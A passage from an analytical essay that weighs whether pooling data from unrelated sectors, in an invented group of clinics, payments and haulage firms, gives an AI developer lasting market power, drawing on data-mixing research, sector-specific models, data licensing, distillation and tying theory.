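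The largest synergy estimates are +2.55 for code with science and +2.40 for code with maths. Questions and answers with web pages come close, at +2.39, and the clearest interference is between maths and books. Topical resemblance doesn't explain the pattern. In samples of documents from each domain, code and maths were less alike than web pages and books, a pair with no synergy. Other surprising combinations may therefore be possible, perhaps even between sectors. But code, maths and science all involve precise, step-by-step reasoning, and there is no obvious similar link between medical notes and engine readings.

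The evidence for the pairwise effects is much weaker than the evidence for the γs. Adding the pairwise effects raised the median share of variation explained across the tests only from 0.906 to 0.912, and it lowered the mean from 0.906 to 0.903 and the worst result from 0.874 to 0.866. Nearly all the improvement comes from knowing which domains suit which test.

Eight domains also make 28 pairs, which is a lot to estimate from these models. About 95% of the variation in their mixtures comes from how much code they contain and how much books, science and legal text, which tend to rise and fall together. The results are associations, as Hamidieh and her co-authors acknowledge, and other differences between the model families could explain some of them.

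Directly measuring the extra benefit of combining code and maths would require four mixtures: one with both, one with only code, one with only maths and one with neither. The DataDecide variants include all but the code-only mixture, so the evidence for an interaction comes partly from comparing models that different organisations built in different ways.

### Testing the predictions on new models

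Hamidieh and colleagues then trained their own models. For each of three tests, they used the mixture their formula predicted would be best, the one it predicted would be worst, and a balanced one with equal shares of seven domains. For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was mostly maths and code, and the predicted worst was mostly books and encyclopedia, as described above. They measured how poorly each model predicted the correct answers, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

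| Test | Size of model (weights) | Predicted best, against balanced | Predicted worst, against balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 12.4% better | 18.6% worse |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 2.1% better | 6.5% worse |
| IFEval | 30 million | 4.3% worse | 6.9% worse |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 16.9% better | 21.9% worse |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 14.7% better | 3.2% better |
| IFEval | 150 million | 3.0% better | No difference |

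The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one in all six comparisons. This is a decent result, because maths made up at most a few percent of the training data for the 52 original models but as much as half of it here. Comparisons with the balanced mixture matched the predictions less consistently. On GSM8K, the larger model did better with the predicted worst mixture than with the balanced one, and on IFEval, the smaller model did worse with the predicted best mixture than with the balanced one.

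The researchers designed these mixtures using only the γs, so the runs don't test bonus tokens. The models are also tiny by current standards. They were too weak to be judged on whether their programs worked, and even among the original 52 models, more than half solved no HumanEval problems. A mixture with equal shares of encyclopedia text, books and code is an odd benchmark, since developers don't train on anything like it.

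Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, used larger models and a more realistic comparison. The team, mostly at Apple, fitted its own formula to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained on 160 different mixtures of seven public text sources. It then trained four models with 7 billion weights on 150 billion tokens each. One used the collection's default proportions, one used equal shares, and two used proportions the formula recommended. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the default model scored 25%, the equal-shares model 30% and the better of the two optimised models 37%. The optimised model also scored 67% against 51% on yes-or-no questions. There was no difference on a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the optimised model did slightly worse than the default on hard science questions, at 40% against 43%.

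All four models used the same seven sources, which anyone can download, and the improvement came entirely from changing the proportions. The same team reports that about 10 to 20 weightings would have been enough to fit the formula. A developer can therefore benefit a good deal from mixing data without owning any exclusive data.

Their formula also implies that, if the sources don't overlap, the best mixture for predicting text from one source is close to that source alone. A developer who only wanted to predict clinical notes would then have little use for lorry data. The formula assumes an endless supply of fresh data from every source, which the authors call unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources. A clinic chain's files would be one such source.

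Data mixtures that work on small models may not work on large ones. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the RegMix method assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays largely the same as models grow. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that its recommended mixtures still outperformed those of other methods on models of up to 55 billion weights, though only about 1.2 billion are active at a time.

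### Why domains help or crowd one another

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) proposes a theory of these interactions in which a model learns the most common skills first. Domains share common skills, such as grammar, basic logic and arithmetic, but each also has many rare, specialised ones. A model of a given size can learn only so many skills, so the rare skills of different domains compete for its capacity. The amount of data also matters, because a model learns a skill less reliably from few examples.

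Different domains can compete for a model's limited capacity. Suppose a model has room for 1,000 skills, and its loss on a domain is 1/√x when it has learned the x most common skills in that domain. Trained on one domain, it has a loss of about 0.032. If it is also trained on a second domain with the same 200 most common skills, it has room for those and 400 specialised skills from each domain. It then covers 600 skills in each, and its loss on the original domain rises to about 0.041. A model would need room for 1,800 skills to reach 0.032 on both domains, compared with a total of 2,000 for two separate models.

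In this picture, the gain from combining domains comes from the skills they share. Developers of general models already teach those skills with web text, so the payments firm's records would add little to them. The specialised knowledge in payment records and clinic files would mostly compete for space in the model, a problem that bigger models reduce. Dai and Zheng assume that specialised skills don't overlap between domains, which rules out cases where rare facts from one domain help a model learn rare facts from another. Even so, their formula matched measured losses better than earlier formulas with more adjustable numbers, and it stayed accurate on simulated data in which up to 40% of the specialised skills were shared.

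Languages are a useful comparison because people write about much the same world in all of them. For *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with data in more than 400 languages. To measure how much one language helps another, they recorded the loss a model reached after training on 42 billion tokens in the target language alone. They then trained a second model on equal parts of the target language and a helper language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If it needed 84 billion, it had seen 42 billion in the target language, so the helper had contributed nothing and the score was zero. Needing 63 billion would give a score of +0.5, and needing more than 84 billion would give a negative score.

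They measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a table of 1,444. Closely related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but average scores were negative: −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B was not significantly correlated with how much B helped A. English was among the five best helpers for 19 of 30 languages, but its own performance suffered most from sharing a model. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language in the table.

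Longpre and colleagues also estimated that quadrupling the number of languages a model handles, without making it worse at the existing ones, takes 2.74 times as many tokens and a model 1.4 times as large. Pooling therefore cuts the data needed for each language by 32%. Training the larger model takes about 3.8 times as much computing power (2.74 × 1.4), whereas training four separate models would take four times as much. Pooling therefore saves only about 4% of the computing power, even though the languages have far more in common than haulage and health care.

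In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration, led by Google DeepMind, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions and trained single models on them. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, the smaller of the two pooled models succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's own method. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, that model did no better than one trained on the laboratory's data alone, and only a much larger pooled model did better. This fits the idea that domains compete for a model's limited capacity. Most of the robots were arms that picked things up and moved them, so their recordings had far more in common than records from unrelated sectors. The institutions also pooled their recordings by agreement, without any acquisitions.

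### Models built for one sector

BloombergGPT was an early test of whether training on a company's records gives a model a large advantage in that company's line of business. The financial data company Bloomberg trained the model, which has 50 billion weights, in 2023 on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. It did better than general models on financial tasks without getting worse at general ones, according to *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025).

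Few have copied the approach since. *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a shift from training financial models from scratch to further training general models such as Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. A good general model can improve with relatively little specialised text. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two small general models, after further training on just 400 million tokens of company filings to the US financial regulator, became better at predicting such filings with no loss of general ability. Those filings are public, so any rival could do the same.

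Such specialisation seems to help most with simple tasks. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) concludes that financial training greatly improves models at classifying text and judging whether news is positive or negative, but that they still trail the best general models on complex reasoning. Its pilot compared small specialised models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were much larger and are now old, so part of the gap reflects size rather than training data.

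*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. General models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic took the top five places on questions with checkable answers, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth. But medical models generally beat the general models they were built from, and one with 32 billion weights outscored considerably larger general models. Medical training therefore helps on medical tasks, but not enough to close the gap with the strongest general models. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) also found leading general models ahead of the best medical ones, and *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that light adaptation was often enough for general models to compete with specialist ones at reading medical images.

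Specialized AI tools do better than general models in some comparisons. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models were less accurate than models built for the task at matching medical terms to entries in standard vocabularies. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for a specialized tool. In that study, 149 American physicians compared anonymous answers from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, with answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 620 questions came from doctors' past queries to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 24.7 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. Claude and Gemini were close to even, and GPT-5.5 lost 21.1 points more than it won.

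OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, which could have favoured its product. Its accuracy lead was smaller but still clear, at 14.1 points, on questions from a separate public benchmark. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to engineering and customisation, and the study does not isolate the effect of OpenEvidence's data. The tool's largest lead was on the quality of its sources, which may depend more on what it looks up than on its training data. In an earlier comparison that *Profiling Hallucinations* cites, general models outperformed OpenEvidence on clinical judgement.

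If a general model beats a medical model at medicine, that could support the cross-sector claim, but I doubt the breadth of its training data is the whole reason. The leading general models are also built with far more computing power and research than specialized models.

 Their breadth also comes largely from the public web, and the specialised models share it, since most of them started out as general models.

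### Records from two sectors in one model

To test premise 1 directly for the invented group, researchers could compare four versions of one general model: one unchanged, one fine-tuned on clinic files, one on payment records, and one on both. Suppose the task is to predict which patients will miss an appointment, and the four versions have error rates of 20%, 15%, 19% and 13%. Clinic files alone lower the error rate by 5 percentage points and payment records alone lower it by 1, so if the gains merely added up, the two together would lower it by 6, to 14%. In this example they lower it by 7, and the extra point is the gain from complementarity.

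None of the experiments on domains, languages, finance or medicine applies this design to records from unrelated businesses. The comparisons of medical and financial models each cover a single sector, and the mixing experiments use public text and concern pretraining. Hamidieh and colleagues leave open whether domains that reinforce each other in pretraining also do so in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). SpacexAI's fine-tuning of Grok on Cursor records involved only one field, programming.

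Longpre and colleagues measured how much data makes training from scratch worthwhile. For a single-language model with 2 billion weights, further training a general multilingual model was better when there were fewer than about 144 billion tokens of data in that language. Training from scratch became better at some point between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. If medical text behaves even roughly like a language, the clinics' 10 billion words are far too few for the group to want to train its own model from scratch. It could start from a general model with public weights, as the financial developers did, without buying a developer.

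The lorries' sensor data differ even more from the data in these experiments. They are streams of numbers, so a developer would have to convert them into text or train the model to accept a new kind of input. By Dai and Zheng's reasoning, the model would need few of the same skills for sensor data as for clinical notes, and learning from the sensor data would take up room in the model.

The linked records of the 1.5 million people whom the payments firm and the clinics share are still the most likely source of any gain from combining sectors. Such a gain would be in predicting things about particular people, and would not necessarily make the model better at writing software, answering legal questions or the other things people use general models for.

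## Whether rivals can match the data or do without it

Suppose that linking 1.5 million people's spending and medical histories does improve the invented group's predictions. Under premise 2, the group gains power only if it can keep that improvement to itself and its rivals need it. A lasting data advantage depends on four conditions:

1. Exclusive access: rivals can't collect, license or buy the same data.
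2. No close substitute: other data, or another method, would not do nearly as well.
3. Returns that do not flatten early: the holder's dataset still gives better results than the smaller one a rival could assemble.
4. Use that generates more data: customers who come for the better product leave data that improve it further.

If rivals can get the data, find a substitute or manage with much less of it, they catch up. A unique archive can stay valuable for years even if nobody adds to it, but most data goes stale, so a firm whose product generates no new data tends to lose its lead.

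### Who else can get the data

Any number of firms can use the same data at once, whereas a lorry can only be in one place. Economists call this property of data non-rivalry, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti worked out what it means for economic growth in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Suppose ten haulage firms each hold engine readings from 4,000 lorries, and each firm's output per worker is proportional to D^0.06, where D is the amount of data it can use. If they share all their data, each has ten times as much, and output per worker rises by about 15% at all ten firms (10^0.06 ≈ 1.15).

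Firms still hoard data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an owner sells less data than would be best for everyone because a competitor might use it to take the owner's business. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe further obstacles. Buyers can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have, they can copy it. A dataset also becomes less valuable to each holder as more firms get access, so a buyer will pay extra for exclusive access.

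Even so, exclusive licences are rare. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 data deals from 2020 to 2025, and the only licence they mark as exclusive is News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, and Shutterstock has licensed stock images to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple for $25 million to $30 million a deal. The other entries they mark as exclusive are corporate purchases. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Salesforce paid about $8 billion for the data management company Informatica.

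The closest parallel to the invented group's clinic data is a deal by Tempus, an American company that collects patient and genetic data. Tempus licensed anonymised records for training medical models, on a non-exclusive basis, for $200 million over three years. A developer can therefore get medical records without buying a clinic. But it would struggle to link anonymised records to the same patients' payments, so it couldn't reproduce the group's most distinctive dataset this way.

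Radsch argues that a licence can be exclusive in practice even if its terms are not. Some deals make switching costly by tying the data to one company's cloud service or paying the owner partly in credits for the buyer's AI products. After Reddit signed with Google, it blocked other companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and for a time only Google's search engine could show new Reddit posts.

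Rivals that match each other's data don't always serve customers better. *Competition over data* (2022) models firms that buy labelled examples to improve their predictions. Each firm's predictions improve but become more like its rivals', and the quality that users experience can fall. A customer whom one firm serves badly is then less likely to find another that does better.

### Synthetic data, distillation and other substitutes

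The simplest substitute for one clinic chain's files is another chain's. A clinic chain can also fine-tune a general model that it downloads for free. The OECD (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* that concentrated control of data and cloud services may favour large providers, while wide access to adaptable models helps newcomers. Downstream markets are those in which firms use AI to make or sell something else, such as health care.

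Synthetic data is material that an AI model produces for training. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a later version of their 2023 paper on foundation models, Korinek and Vipra describe its use as replacing data with computing power. They cite a 2024 estimate that about 70% of the training data for GPT-5, then still in development, would be synthetic.

Synthetic data works best when a program can check the results. Suppose a model attempts 10,000 maths problems with known answers and solves 20% of them. The developer now has 2,000 worked solutions to train on, and the improved model can retry the problems it missed. A program can't check in the same way whether a treatment helped a particular patient, because somebody has to observe the patient. Synthetic data can give a model more practice at a skill, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded. Models trained repeatedly on unfiltered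 output from other models can also get worse, a problem called model collapse.

Radsch considers synthetic data a derivative input, because generating good examples takes a good model, and good models have so far depended on large amounts of real data. This argument is strong for a newcomer who has to build everything alone. It is weaker now that anyone can download a capable model and generate examples with it, though the licence may limit what they do with the results.

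Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 examples that it had generated with its reasoning model, R1. The larger ones performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Developers can block such accounts, but if they sell a model's answers to the public, they can't easily keep every competitor from training on them.

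The economist Joshua Gans, as Korinek and Vipra report, distinguishes training data, which go into building a model, from input data, which the model needs each time someone uses it. Distillation leaves out the input data. Suppose the invented group trains a model that predicts illness from spending and medical histories, and a rival copies it perfectly. The rival still can't make a prediction about Mrs Smith without her records. The group's lead would then rest on its input data, and Mrs Smith could end it by giving the rival those records, if the rules let her take them with her.

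### How soon more data stops helping

According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, the performance of language models improves as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents typically between 0.3 and 0.5. On such a curve, more data always helps. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's data, the part of its error that more data could remove is about 2 to 3.2 times as large as the leader's (10^0.3 to 10^0.5).

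The advantage may still be small, because this part of the error shrinks as datasets grow. Under the scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model with 10 billion weights would have a loss of 2.06 after training on 1 trillion tokens and 2.01 after training on 10 trillion. Tenfold more text of the same kind would reduce the loss by only about 2%, though both amounts are well beyond the range of the data used to fit the formula.

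Flattening works differently for the group's linked records. Suppose a rival payments firm contracts with another clinic chain, and they find 600,000 people in common, against the group's 1.5 million. For an illness that affects one person in a hundred, the group has 15,000 cases and the rival has 6,000. The rival's estimates are about 1.6 times (√2.5) less precise, but 6,000 cases may be plenty. For an illness that affects one person in 100,000, the group has 15 cases and the rival has six. Extra records matter much more here, although even 15 cases are too few to learn anything complicated. A large dataset therefore keeps its advantage longest on rare events, such as unusual diseases or new types of fraud.

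### Learning across users and from one user's history

When a product collects data from its customers, it can create a feedback loop in which a better product attracts more customers, who supply more data, which improves the product again. In a 2020 paper on what they call data-enabled learning, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways this can happen. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone. In within-user learning, the product improves for each customer as the firm collects more of that customer's data.

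The payments firm's fraud detection learns from all 10 million customers what fraud looks like, and from each customer's past spending which payments are normal for that person. Suppose learning across customers gives a quality score of 100 × n/(n + 100,000), where n is the number of customers.

| Customers | Quality score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50.0 |
| 1 million | 90.9 |
| 10 million | 99.0 |

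Suppose also that each point is worth €1 a year to a customer. An entrant with 100,000 customers has to charge each of them €49 a year less than the payments firm does, which costs it €4.9 million a year. With a million customers, the discount falls to about €8 each, or €8.1 million a year. That is roughly the most it will have to spend in any year, because beyond that size the discount shrinks faster than the customer base grows. An entrant with decent funding can catch up, unless the payments firm cuts its own prices to stop it.

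If within-user learning is also worth two points for every year of a customer's history, up to ten, a customer who switches to the entrant after five years gives up ten points in the first year, then eight, six, four and two as the entrant learns. The total is 30 points, or €30. The entrant has to compensate each such customer for this loss, however many customers it already has. It can compete on equal terms for people who have no history with any provider and for people who can bring their history with them.

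If the group also uses medical files, it will know more about the 1.5 million people who are both patients and payments customers, and they will lose more by leaving. The other 8.5 million payments customers could leave as easily as before.

Radsch thinks dominance is more likely when a product combines both kinds of learning. She cites Hagiu and Wright (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, on whether data advantages correct themselves. A lead is more likely to fade if returns diminish or if customers use several services at once, as many people do with chatbots.

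A lead can also grow even when a little extra data barely helps a firm learning on its own. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulates firms that learn by trial and error while competing for users. The lagging firm has to try options it knows little about, some of which turn out badly. Users who notice go elsewhere, which leaves it with fewer people to learn from. In the simulations, a small head start in data led to a large difference in eventual market share. If enough users picked a firm at random, the better algorithm still won, but a small number of such users made almost no difference. Like the earlier paper, *Competing Bandits* (2020), a theoretical paper, criticizes economists who expect diminishing returns to dampen feedback loops. It argues that they overlook how a better algorithm collects better data as well as more of it.

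The feedback loop from user data seems weaker for general models than for search or payments. Korinek and Vipra consider it material but say user data are not the main source of quality gains. They also report Gans's result that lagging firms can benefit from data-enabled learning if returns to extra data fall quickly enough, because they then learn more from each new customer than the leader does.

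### Abbott and Marar against Radsch

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar (2025) of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University argue in detail that data isn't a barrier to entry. They treat data as a capital cost like any other, and say entrants can raise money from investors, scrape the web, use open datasets or buy licences. They also quote Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne's argument that firms use data to improve their products, so calling data an entry barrier amounts to calling any improvement an entry barrier.

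They also point out that the companies with the most user data did not lead. OpenAI was well ahead of Google and Meta in September 2023, although Google had search and Meta had its social networks. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In January 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, had 73.8% of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 13.5%.

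These examples show that owning a lot of user data is not enough to win. The data may still help, since Google might have fallen further behind without it. A 73.8% share for products built on one developer's models is a high concentration, even if the lead came from something other than data.

Abbott and Marar argue that suitable data matter more than large amounts. In their example, a facial recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 faces of varied race and gender than with a million of a single gender or race. That is a good argument against hoarding more of the same data, but it doesn't rebut concerns about cross-sector data, because people with those concerns also say that variety matters most.

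Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that most popular models, including GPT-4 and Grok, were trained entirely on data available on the web, but OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also lists private data from partners and conversations with users. Web data has also become harder to access. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers.

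Radsch argues that the number of datasets a firm holds matters less than its control over how future data are generated and who may use them. Her concept of layered data power covers the data a firm already holds, its power to set terms for access, and the new data its products generate. The strongest example is Google, which a US court has found to hold an illegal monopoly in search. Website owners worry that if they refuse to let Google use their pages for AI features, they will lose visibility in its search results. A smaller AI developer has no such leverage and may have to pay for content that Google gets in exchange for search visibility. Platforms can also restrict other companies' use of their data. Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks its terms of service, but it uses YouTube videos for its own models.

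The two positions overlap considerably. Radsch concedes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive if it stays non-exclusive, and Abbott and Marar accept that antitrust law should act against firms that abuse control of an important input. They disagree mainly about whether the abuse is already happening and whether the authorities should wait for it before acting. The Google example is persuasive, but Google's leverage comes from its strength in search and would exist even if search data and web pages were no more useful together than apart. The invented group has no comparable leverage, because its clinics can decide who uses their own patients' future records but can't make other clinics hand over theirs.

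### Data against computing power and algorithms

A firm could satisfy all four conditions and still gain little power if something other than data determines who has the best AI. Korinek and Vipra expect computing power to remain a bottleneck. They report that leading developers increased the computing power behind their largest models by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years. They cite xAI, which reached the top three of a public ranking within 17 months of its founding, as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter.

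Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts more emphasis on algorithms, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is only about five times a common estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

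Kaplan's article also gives evidence on how much pretraining matters. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for the loss after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, with capability measured on an index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
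| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A larger or better archive of text mainly lowers pretraining loss, so it can't explain these differences.

Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of data, made up of tasks, reliable ways to check answers and sometimes expert judgement. Developers can commission much of this. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Mercor, a company that hires specialists to write training material, was earning revenue at a rate of about $450 million a year in 2025. If "algorithmic progress" means every gain that extra computing power doesn't explain, some of it may come from better data. But a company that owns clinics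 gets no lasting advantage from data that other developers can order from a supplier.

Methods also spread between companies. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the previous two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. He suggests that Anthropic may have sped up because it made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, OpenAI's lead in method lasted about a year.

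Better algorithms needn't favour firms with little data, however. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, separate an access effect, which lets more firms reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which improves results for firms that already have plenty of data. Suppose performance is d/(d + 10), where d is the amount of data. A data-rich firm with d = 100 scores 90.9% and a data-poor firm with d = 5 scores 33.3%. An algorithm that makes every example count twice raises the scores to 95.2% and 50%. The data-poor firm gains more points, but if each point earns €0.10 per customer, it gains €1.7 million from a million customers, while the data-rich firm gains about €43 million from 100 million customers. And if customers only accept a product that scores at least 95%, as they might with a driverless lorry,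 the better algorithm lets only the data-rich firm sell one.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that doesn't need customers' data. A laboratory can use better models to speed up its research and so build even better ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in research at Anthropic. He puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have expanded the computing power it gives researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the disagreement hard for outsiders to settle.

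The model Tadepalli uses makes progress in software proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Doubling computing power alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.45 = 1.37, and doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. The formula does not include data. That is an assumption, not a finding, but it is telling that someone trying to explain why one developer pulled ahead could leave data out.

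Computing power and algorithms also reinforce each other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain in efficiency at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. A company with few chips may therefore never find out how good its idea is. So if AI capability is concentrating, scarce computing power and the research it supports seem a likelier cause than data from unrelated sectors.

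### The leading developers in late 2026

If broad data holdings decided who builds the best AI, the companies with the most varied services should have the strongest models. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Developer | Own services that can supply data | Standing of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude chats and coding sessions, if users allow it | Top three |
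| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex | Top three |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Gemini and other products | Top three |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Behind the top three |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing, GitHub | Behind the top three |
| SpacexAI | X, Grok, Cursor | Behind the top three |

Four of the six developers own large services that people used before chatbots became popular, but only one of those four is in the top three. The other two in the top three are the developers without such services. This is evidence against the idea that data from many services is decisive.

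But six companies are a very small sample. Of the 20 possible top threes, four include both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this pattern would appear one time in five even if rank had nothing to do with data. The companies also differ in money, chips, staff and how early they began work on language models. Google has far more data than Anthropic, but it also designs its own chips, so its place in the top three can't be credited to data or chips alone.

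The order changes quickly too. The public ranking that Korinek and Vipra used in November 2024 had OpenAI first, followed by Google, xAI and Anthropic, but users would have preferred Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 42% of the time. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has since taken the lead on Epoch's index. Google's and X's stores of data didn't shrink in those two years, so something else must have changed the order.

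A better test would compare two versions of one company's model, trained with and without the data from its other businesses. A developer could run this test privately. Rankings can't replace it, and these rankings are even weaker evidence about unrelated sectors, because most of the services in the table are search engines, social networks, chatbots and programming tools. Google's parent company, Alphabet, comes closest to the invented group, with a payments service, Fitbit's fitness trackers and Waymo's driverless taxis. But owning such data doesn't mean training on it, and Google's public summary of its training data lists no payment or medical records.

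## Conglomerate effects in theory and how data changes them

Premise 3 of the cross-sector claim is that merging firms from unrelated sectors extends or entrenches a strong position. Economists usually presume the opposite, because such a merger removes no competitor. A critic of the merger therefore has to explain how strength in one market could weaken competition in the other.

The traditional explanation is leverage, in which a firm with a monopoly over one product makes its customers take a second product too. It can do this by tying, which means refusing to sell the first without the second, or by bundling, which means selling the two as a package, often at a discount. From the 1950s, economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that leverage usually gains the monopolist nothing.

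### The single-monopoly-profit argument

Suppose a firm has a monopoly on product A, which costs €2 to make and is worth €10 to each of 100 customers. Product B is worth €7 to each of the same customers, and many firms make it for €4 and sell it at that price. If the monopolist sells A alone for €10, it earns €8 per customer.

Now suppose the monopolist refuses to sell A without B. The pair is worth €17 to a customer, but a customer who turns it down can still buy B elsewhere for €4 and be €3 better off. The most the monopolist can charge for the pair is therefore €14. The pair costs €6 to make, so the monopolist again earns €8. Tying adds nothing to the monopoly profit it already earns on A, because every extra euro it charges for B reduces what customers will pay for A by a euro.

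On this reasoning, a firm that ties probably has a harmless motive, such as saving on packaging or delivery. It may also want to earn more from customers who value the products differently. Suppose one customer values A at €10 and B at €3, another values A at €3 and B at €10, and both products cost nothing to make. With separate prices, the firm can earn at most €20, by charging €10 for each product. If it sells them as a package for €13, both customers buy and it earns €26, without excluding any rival.

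Elhauge (2009), in *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory*, attacked the argument's assumptions. The most important one for mergers is that tying leaves the market for B as competitive as before.

### How tying can drive out a rival

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, dropped the assumption that the market for the second product is competitive. He pointed out that the critics of leverage theory had all made this assumption, so their models could not show whether tying might make that market less competitive.

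In a variant of the example, only the monopolist and one rival make B. The monopolist's B costs €4 a unit to make. The rival's costs €3 a unit plus €50 a year in fixed costs. Without tying, the rival sells B to all 100 customers for just under €4, earning about €100 before fixed costs and about €50 after them. The monopolist earns €800 from A.

If the monopolist ties, customers have to choose between the pair and the rival's B on its own. Even if the rival sells B at its cost of €3, leaving a customer €4 better off, the monopolist can match that by selling the pair for €13 and still earn €7 per customer. The rival sells nothing, can't cover its fixed costs and leaves the market. The monopolist then raises the price of the pair to €17 and earns €1,100 a year. Each customer loses the €3 they used to gain from buying B.

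Tying is risky here because the monopolist earns only €700 while the rival stays in the market, €100 less than without tying. The rival might stay if it expects the monopolist to stop tying. The threat to keep tying is credible only if the monopolist can't easily undo the tie, for example because it has engineered the two products into one.

Garces (2012), in *An Introduction to Whinston's Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*, names two other conditions: entry into the second market must involve fixed costs, and competition there must be imperfect. Most customers for B must also want A, or the rival can survive by selling to the others. Haulage firms serve businesses with goods to move and clinics serve people who are ill, so a monopoly in one market would give its owner little to tie to the other.

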